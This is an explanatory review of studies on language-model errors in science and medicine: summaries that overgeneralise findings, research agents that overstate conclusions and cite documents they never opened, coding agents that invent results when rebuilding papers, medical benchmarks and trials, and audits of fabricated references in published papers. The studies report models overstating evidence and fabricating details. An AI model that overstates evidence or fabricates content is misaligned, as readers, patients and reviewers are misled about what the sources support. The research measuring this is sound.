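| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
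| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse in every model that received both prompts, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess at the reason. They suggest that models overgeneralize in general because people who rate answers during post-training prefer confident, widely applicable statements to careful ones. A follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), raises another possibility, that models treat sweeping statements about science as more credible than they are.

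To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. Peters and Chin-Yee reported that these models' summaries were nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain a broad conclusion.

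"Five times more likely" is easy to misread, because the figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to

3.23 / (1 + 3.23) = 76%.

In that case the models' share would be less than twice the experts'. The same applies to the study's finding that LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times more likely to generalise than the original abstracts, where the shares were 89% and 20% respectively.

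The choice of models and experts also affects the comparison. Claude was not included, although its summaries of abstracts were the closest to their sources. *Journal Watch* employs specialists who write for other specialists. University press officers, who have reasons to make a finding sound important, might have done no better than the models.

A more serious objection is that the second sign, a change from past to present tense, can be harmless. One published example of overgeneralisation is a DeepSeek summary in which weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the abstract has "was associated". That change would mislead few readers. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. The totals may therefore include many harmless changes, and medical journals' preference for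 the past tense could explain part of the experts' advantage.

Other examples would matter to a doctor. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the dose and duration and added a general claim about safety. To find out how common such cases are, someone would have to sort the overgeneralised summaries by whether they could change a decision.

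### Conclusions stronger than their sources, October 2026

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tests for overstated conclusions without relying on tense. Seven systems wrote long reports with citations on general, mostly non-medical research questions from four existing test sets. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model grader then compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or higher meant the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

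On the largest set of questions, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 reached that level, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Every system had a rate of at least 22% on every set. These systems are current or recent, so exaggeration has persisted even though invented references have become much less common.

The model grader was probably too strict. Two people also scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the grader's scores of 3 or more. But the two people often disagreed about the exact score, so there may be no precise rate to find.

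One cause identified in the study is that the models didn't open most of the documents they cited. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the text shown in the search results. Limitations usually come late in a paper, where a model that has read only a snippet won't see them.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again. They varied whether they gave the model the full documents and whether they told it to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

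| Share of conclusions materially too strong | Luna 5.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, and together they removed more than half of the exaggerated conclusions. This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that a request for accuracy backfired even though the models had the whole text. The models are newer, but the instructions also differed. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy, whereas these instructions addressed how strong a claim the evidence allows. An author who wants a faithful summary should probably supply the full paper and explicitly ask for its limits.

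### Rebuilding a published paper

Some systems now write entire papers, including the methods and results of experiments. To count the false statements in such a paper, a checker needs to know what happened in the study. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) therefore started from 51 published computer science papers. They reduced each one to an overview of about 460 words and asked a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads and writes files on its own, to write the paper again from the overview. The agent also received the paper's tables, figures, section headings and reference list, and its code where available.

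A language model then split the new paper into separate claims and compared them with the original. It classed each claim as supported, neutral or contradictory, and another agent rechecked the contradictions. The main count included only major contradictions, such as a wrong number, a fabricated result or an incorrect description of the method. A separate score from 1 to 5 measured how well the new paper presented the original's content.

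| Agent and model | Major false statements per paper | Presentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 10.2 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 3.59 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 3.49 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | 3.86 |
| Claude Code as a team of agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 3.82 |

Sonnet 4.6 wrote better-presented papers than GPT-5.4, covering the original paper's main points better, but its papers contained more than three times as many major false statements.

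Most of the false statements were in the methods and experiments sections, which readers are least able to check. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4 false statements per paper, with 8.3 in those sections and 0.2 in the abstract. Invented references had almost disappeared, at 0.2 per paper for Sonnet 4.6 and none for either GPT model, because the agents had a reference list to work from. A journal that screened these papers only by looking up their references would therefore have missed almost all of the false statements.

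The true number of inventions is probably higher than the table shows. Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged statements by hand and found that 96% were real errors, but they did not look for errors that the procedure had missed. Under the rules, a plausible detail that an agent added about an experiment could also count as neutral if the original paper didn't mention it. The table also leaves out exaggeration, which counted as minor.

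Much of the invented content filled gaps in the material the models were given. For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues tried a longer overview of about 1,500 words, with more detail on the methods and experimental design. Major false statements fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper for Sonnet 4.6, and from 8.8 to 5.8 for Sonnet 4. Researchers who ask a model to write a full methods section from brief notes therefore risk getting invented details, which only they can easily spot because they know what they did.

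The test has no human comparison, and one would be hard to add. The people who wrote the original papers knew far more than the overview contained, and a stranger who had to write a complete paper from 460 words might also guess, though a person would be more likely to leave a gap or ask. The test also covers only computer science, and papers with less mathematics tended to have better results, so its rates may not apply to clinical research.

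### A conference for papers by AI

The Agents4Science conference of October 2025 required every paper to have an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 complete submissions, most of them about AI itself and a few about medicine. One entry came from the system described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai and colleagues, 2025), which starts from an existing paper and tries to extend it. Miyai and colleagues found that the writing stage was especially prone to fabricated content and to text that did not match the experiments.

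An automatic checker searched the web for every reference in the submissions. It found a match for all the references in 111 papers, or 44%, and flagged at least one in each of the other 142. A flag means only that the checker found no match, so some flagged references may exist.

Even if only a small share of references were bad, 56% of papers could have a flag, just as a low rate of false sentences can put an error in many long answers. With 27 references per paper, an independent 3% chance of a flag for each reference would produce that share. However, the human co-authors had been free to check the papers before submitting them. Searching for each title would have taken an hour or two, and it seems that many did not do it.

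In their comments on the models' limitations, several co-authors also reported overclaiming, in which the model called a finding significant when the evidence was weak.

The organisers also used language models as reviewers, and these caught some errors that could be found by reading the paper alone. One paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Another named one gene as the best predictor of patients' outcomes in one place and a different gene elsewhere. If the text and the table had both contained the same invented number, a reviewer would have needed the data or code to discover it.

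## Language models measured against physicians

A model's error rate is easier to interpret alongside an expert baseline, such as the physicians' discharge summaries in the study by Williams and colleagues. But studies that include people make one of three comparisons, and news reports often confuse them.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A model alone against physicians | Whether the model's written answers are better than theirs |
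| Physicians with a model against physicians without one | Whether the model improves physicians' work |
| Members of the public with a model against members of the public without one | Whether people at home make better decisions with it |

A model can do well in the first comparison and be of little use in the other two, because a person may leave out an important symptom or ignore a good suggestion. Trials can directly measure whether a model helps the people using it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial that randomly assigned 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The difference between the groups shows how GPT-4 affects physicians' performance, which GPT-4's own test score doesn't measure.

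### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the best-known test of the first kind. It has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional, and the model being tested writes the next reply. A language model generated most of the conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a later collection of medical tests. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, and physicians wrote the rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

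Each criterion adds points for something the reply should contain or subtracts points for something it shouldn't. A model grader decides which criteria the reply meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. In this invented example, a parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care now | +10 | Yes | No |
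| Asks about feeding and wet nappies | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −6 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |

If reply B had left out the advice to wait but still not mentioned emergency care, it would have scored 50%, not far below reply A. But a newborn with a fever may have a dangerous infection, and the parent would still not know to go to hospital. A model's overall HealthBench score averages thousands of replies, so it doesn't show how many were like reply B.

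HealthBench also has two subsets. HealthBench Consensus tests critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care, against 34 criteria that several physicians validated. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which the best models of the time scored below 32%. In OpenAI's chart of seven models, o3 scored 59.8% on the full test and 31.6% on the hard subset, while GPT-4o scored 32.0% and 0.0%. All seven scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on the consensus criteria. A company could therefore make the same model look nearly ready for patients or far from ready, depending on which subset it chose.

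Physicians wrote their own replies to HealthBench conversations to provide a human baseline. GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI also let physicians edit replies written by models. Their edits improved replies from the September 2024 models but did not raise the scores of replies from the April 2025 models.

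The later replies still had room for improvement, since o3 missed about 40% of the available points. The physicians probably had different priorities from those reflected in the rubric. A doctor answering a message might reasonably ask one question or give two sentences of advice, whereas a rubric with ten criteria favours a long reply that covers everything. The physicians' low scores therefore partly reflect how they write messages. The grader, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models being compared, though its verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

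### Results for the models of 2026

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote its conversations, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder) reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

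OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for six models. OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, which reduces the advantage of long replies.

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI wrote the test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so small differences between companies deserve little weight. Claude Fable 5.1 may also have lost points because OpenAI replaced its refusals with replies from Claude Opus 5, which scored lower. The percentages are not shares of correct answers, so Astra's 63.4% doesn't mean that 36.6% of its replies contained an error.

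The same announcement gives GPT-6 Astra 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark counts a model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, such as saying it can open a file when it can't, and does not test medical facts.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) comes closer to measuring a medical error rate. Automatic monitors flag possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health answers, and in June 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of answers with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months. It gave no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, a difference that would matter to a patient. The monitors can also miss errors or flag correct answers.

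The June article describes another comparison, in which physicians answered typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their answers with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 answers in all. The panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, higher than the physicians' on accuracy, completeness, communication and the other criteria. GPT-5.5 Instant also missed a warning sign or failed to ask for information it needed less often than the physicians did.

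The panel avoided one weakness of a fixed rubric because it could recognise a good short answer. But chatbots have a familiar style, so panel members could often have guessed which answers came from a chatbot without being told. A polished answer may then have earned higher marks for accuracy too.

### NOHARM: harm from what an answer adds or leaves out

HealthBench scores many qualities of a reply, while *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whether following the advice could injure a patient. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who developed SourceCheckup.) The results below are from the study's mid-2026 revision, which used newer models.

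The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. The researchers chose 100 cases from 4,356 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated illness to the patient's history. With the originals, that gave 1,100 test items.

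Eight language models then proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, sensible or not. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, separately rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Judgement | Error counted |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do it | Mild, moderate or severe harm if the answer leaves it out |
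| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do it | Mild, moderate or severe harm if the answer recommends it |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. For actions that were clearly right or wrong, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction, which is dangerous advice even if it contains no invented facts.

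The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. It combines precision, the weighted share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions, one with a weight of 24, two with 8 and four with 1, for a total of 44. An answer that omits only the most important action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%. If everything it recommends is appropriate, precision is 100% and F1 is 62.5%. Without weights, recall would be 6/7, or 86%.

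Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical search tools, which look up medical articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that medical models did worse than general ones, because those were models with extra medical training, not search tools.

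Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, there would be potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. This is a useful baseline, though a low bar for a medical adviser. The worst model's advice had that potential in 24.6% of cases, and the best model's in 2.9%.

These rates probably overstate how often following the advice would hurt someone. The model grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor may arrange without being told. The doctor reading the answer would also notice some of the gaps. Harm from an omission depends on the reader treating the answer as complete, and readers who know the subject well are least likely to do that.

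### Generalist physicians on the same cases

For the human comparison, 101 practising generalists in the United States each wrote management plans for six of the 100 cases. They wrote two with internet search and medical references but no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied, so practice effects should roughly cancel out.

The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever sent the chatbot a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. The difference between scores with and without AI was larger when the researchers grouped plans by whether the physician had actually used it, but that comparison is less trustworthy because physicians who choose to consult a chatbot may differ in skill from those who don't.

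The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it, because each included things the other missed. Combining models helped for a similar reason. When one model reviewed another's answer, the result was on average 2.6 points better than when a model reviewed its own, although the gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

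In practice, a physician can't accept everything a chatbot suggests. Some suggestions will be unsafe for that patient, and a long list of reasonable tests takes time and money, which the NOHARM ratings leave out by design. Still, the calculation shows that these physicians missed much of the available benefit by not using good advice.

### What makes a baseline fair

NOHARM compares physicians and models fairly in some important respects. The physicians had nearly the same instructions as the models, and the same grader scored both with the same rubric. In the condition without AI, the physicians could use search and reference works, as doctors normally do. Results from a test that let a model search the internet but made doctors answer from memory would have little bearing on medical practice.

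The choice of specialty favours the models. Primary care doctors had referred these cases to specialists, so at least one generalist had found each case difficult. Beating generalists on such cases is valuable where patients wait months for a specialist, but it doesn't show that a model can match a cardiologist on heart disease. Testing that would require cardiologists to write plans for the same cases under the same conditions.

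Even specialists might have scored well below 100%. In 61% of the cases, reviewing specialists made small changes before approving them, either adding missing case details or revising the recommendations, for instance by adding tests. Some of the original specialists' replies would therefore probably have lost points for omissions under the final rubric.

The rubric may also favour the models because it started with actions that language models suggested. A physician could earn no credit for a sensible action that none of the eight models had suggested. To check whether a model grader might favour its own developer's models, Wu and colleagues tried graders from several companies. The Claude and Gemini graders also ranked OpenAI's models highest, which is some evidence against that bias.

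The effect of time is harder to judge. OpenAI's physicians had no time limit, which gave them a better chance of answering well than a doctor with a full waiting room. A model that still outperforms them has passed a stricter test in that respect. But the physicians may not have used the extra time, particularly since no real patient was waiting. A fair report would include how much time they spent and how long their answers were.

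### Physicians given flawed advice

The NOHARM trial measured what happened when physicians had access to a strong model. A smaller trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice from a model. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. From June to August 2025, each worked through six vignettes in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional references. Half the physicians received correct recommendations for every vignette, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

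| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The average for the second group combines flawed and unflawed vignettes, so it understates the effect of an error. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three vignettes with correct advice, their reasoning score on the flawed ones must have been

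2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7%,

about 23 points lower than with correct advice. The same calculation for the first-choice diagnosis also gives 61.7%, a fall of about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger still, since the rest could not have been misled by it.

In the trial, physicians given flawed chatbot advice did worse than those given correct advice. There was no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether they also did worse than they would have on their own. The flawed advice may have led some physicians to drop a correct diagnosis, or it may only have failed to help those who would have missed it anyway.

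Errors in half the vignettes are also far more frequent than a physician would expect from a good system in 2026. If the advice were wrong in 5% of cases and each error lowered scores by 23 points, the average loss would be just over one point (0.05 × 23 = 1.15). A small gain on the other 95% would more than make up for that. The patients in the 5% could still be worse off than if their doctor had not used the chatbot. Physicians might also check less carefully as errors become rarer, in which case each error would do more damage. The trial didn't test this because it didn't vary the error rate.

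### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested people without medical training in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 with models that are now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (which searches the web).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of the three models or anything they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant played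 the patient in up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants without a model were more likely to name a relevant condition than those with one, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, for example, about 47% of the others would have. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care, with 43.0% of all responses correct. The models alone averaged 56.3%, so they often recommended the wrong level of care even with the full scenario.

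The table shows that information was lost at two points. The first was between the first and second rows, where participants often didn't tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Doctors had already picked out the details that mattered for the written scenario, but real patients have to do this themselves.

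The second and third rows differ because participants failed to use suggestions that were in the conversation. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants had little success in choosing between them, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. When a right suggestion and a wrong one are both expressed confidently, a person has little basis for preferring the right one.

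Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants weren't ill, and each received only £2.25, so they may have written less than a worried patient would. This applies to the control group too, so it is a poor explanation for the difference between groups, but it could explain some of the gap between the participants and the models alone.

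Bean and colleagues used the same scenarios to test whether a language model playing the patient could reveal such problems. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did well in different scenarios. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were also a poor guide to how people did. HealthBench has a related limit, because it scores the reply to a fixed conversation and can't measure what the reader does next.

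A newer chatbot might do better with the same participants. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for missing information more often, which addresses the first of the two losses. This helps less with the second, since a person can still ignore or misunderstand a correct answer. Only a trial with real users can measure either improvement.

### A better average with rare severe errors

On written cases that already contain the relevant facts, the strongest models of 2026 match or beat physicians who answer without AI. This holds for typical health questions and for comparisons with generalists on specialist problems. The results don't extend to comparisons with specialists in their own fields, or to gathering the facts by examining a patient.

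A model can win such a comparison and still be more dangerous in some cases. Suppose a physician loses 5 points out of 100 on every case through small omissions. A model loses 2 points on 97 cases out of 100 and 80 points on the other three. Its average loss is

(97 × 2 + 3 × 80) / 100 = 4.3 points,

so it beats the physician on average, yet only the model made serious mistakes. A hospital that saw only the two averages would choose the model without knowing about the three patients.

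The variation can appear even when a user repeats a question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that the HealthBench scores of 2025 models drop by a third when only the worst of several replies counts. A model that averages 60% would then score about 40%. A patient normally sees one reply and can't tell whether it is one of the worst.

Rare errors are also difficult to count. If a system made no severe errors in 100 independent cases, its true rate could still be 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without one about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). As with the repeated passages in Topaz and colleagues' test, NOHARM's 1,100 items aren't independent. The correlation between versions of the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, a standard formula gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

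1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 183 and 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.85) = 116.

That is enough to distinguish a system that makes severe errors in 3% of cases from one that makes them in 25%, but far too few cases to reliably detect an error that affects one patient in a thousand. A study would need about 3,000 independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing such an error even once.

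## Fabricated references in published papers

Authors, reviewers and editors can remove invented references before publication, so tests of chatbots don't measure how many reach readers. Two groups published large audits of the scientific literature in May 2026. Both found that references to nonexistent works became much more common from mid-2024, but one group's rate for biomedical papers was about twenty times the other's.

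### The Lancet audit

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2,471,758 papers that appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. The papers had 125.6 million references, and the group checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (PMID). Topaz also led the test of 26 models, which took most of its passages from this audit.

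Software compared each reference with the PubMed record listed under its number. The group filtered out mismatches caused by formatting faults, partly with a language model, then searched for the remaining titles in the four indexes used in the 26-model test. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the indexes. If the paper was real but had the wrong number, they counted it only as a reference error.

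This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. When three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries, the system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was not. The group didn't estimate how many fabrications the system missed.

The audit produced two rates that are easy to confuse, the share of papers affected and the number of fabricated references.

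| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?"), a Chinese news article, that 57 in every 10,000 papers contained fabricated references in 2026, but the correct figure is 36. The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold from 2023. The number of fabricated references rose more, about fourteenfold, because each affected paper contained more of them on average. Most headlines report a twelvefold rise, which compares fabricated references in 2023 with those in the last quarter of 2025.

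The rise from one paper in 458 to one in 277 also overstates growth at the start of 2026, because the earlier figure is an average for all of 2025. Fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose by only 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and early 2026.

Review articles had a higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). These figures must be shares of papers affected, because the overall share in the audit, 11.4 per 10,000, fits between them if about one paper in eight was a review. The audit also found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but that figure would fit only if nearly all the papers were reviews. Reviews tend to have long reference lists, so the gap doesn't prove that a given reference in a review is more likely to be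 false. The gap still matters to doctors, who often read a review instead of the studies behind it.

Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In one 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine after bladder removal, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. Each invented reference was on the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors, so a reviewer would have had little reason to doubt it without searching for the title.

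Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. That leaves about 45 papers on which they had acted. Many of the others had been in print for only a few months, so some may have been corrected since.

### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint repositories arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They checked only the titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong year or journal still passed.

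A search of two large databases matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest cited web pages and other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software extracted badly. After a language model helped remove or repair these, 1.54% still had no match, and a Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

Even then, an unmatched reference wasn't necessarily an invention. Obscure works and garbled titles had gone unmatched before ChatGPT existed, at a fairly stable rate. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline:

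hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 13 had none in 2025. The method would then estimate that 3 of every 1,000 references in 2025 were hallucinated. It can't identify which 3 of the 13 they are, so it can't show that a particular paper contains a hallucinated reference.

| Repository | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
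|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in late 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in the four repositories for 2025, assuming that the August trends continued to the end of the year. They call this estimate conservative because they counted only nonexistent titles and did not count spelling errors.

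The subtraction works only if ordinary failures to match stayed constant. They may have increased, because papers from 2025 cite very recent work that the databases may not yet include, whereas work cited in 2021 has had years to be added. Google Scholar adds new work quickly and should have removed most of these cases. Zhao and colleagues also ran further checks, which gave consistent estimates.

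### Why the totals are so far apart

The *Lancet* group found 4,046 fabrications in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many for PubMed Central in a single month. The preprint repositories therefore don't explain the difference. Nor does the size of the PubMed Central collection, because the rates per reference also disagree. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate for late 2025 comes to

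51.3 / (10,000 × 39.3) = 0.013%,

compared with 0.27% in the other audit.

The PMID requirement is probably the main reason. PubMed gives these numbers to real articles, so an invented article has none of its own. The *Lancet* audit could include an invented article only if its reference had another paper's number, either because a model had supplied one or because a publisher's software had attached the number of a similar-looking article. Any fabrication without a number fell into the 23% of references that the group set aside, along with books and websites.

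The 23% of references without a PMID could account for the missing fabrications. At the *Lancet* rate, 100,000 references from late 2025 would include about 10 fabrications among the 77,000 with a PMID, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rate implies about 270 in all. If the other 260 were all among the 23,000 references without a PMID, they would make up 1.1% of that group, which is plausible. Nobody has checked those references, though, and some of the 260 may instead have had PMIDs that the *Lancet* group's filters failed to flag.

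The audits also treat doubtful cases differently. The *Lancet* group counted a reference only if it failed all of their checks, which suits an audit that points to individual papers. Zhao and colleagues' total includes every kind of unmatched reference that became more common after 2022, whatever the reason. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as a better estimate of the scale, though it is less clear what their total contains.

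### Are language models the cause?

The *Lancet* group couldn't determine what caused the fabrications, as Practical Neurology notes. In its letter, the group lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as possible explanations other than careless use of AI. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that it was "very reasonable that AI is highly associated with them now".

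The rise in fabricated references came well after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. According to The Decoder, the *Lancet* rate stayed flat through 2023 and climbed from mid-2024, and the group points out that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. Even a 200-day lag would only account for a delay until June 2023, about a year before the rise. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references in preprints, which appear within days of submission, also began their steepest rise in mid-2024, so slow journals can't be the main reason for the delay.

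Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers first used chatbots to polish their prose and started using them to find references only when AI search and research assistants arrived, which would explain the delay. Although search makes models less likely to invent a reference, the total number of invented references could still rise if researchers made many more requests.

Signs of AI-assisted writing provide more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more hallucinated references in fields that used the models more. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in AI use account for about a fifth of the variation in hallucinated references between fields (0.44² = 0.19). Other differences between fields could contribute to this correlation, but individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated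 references.

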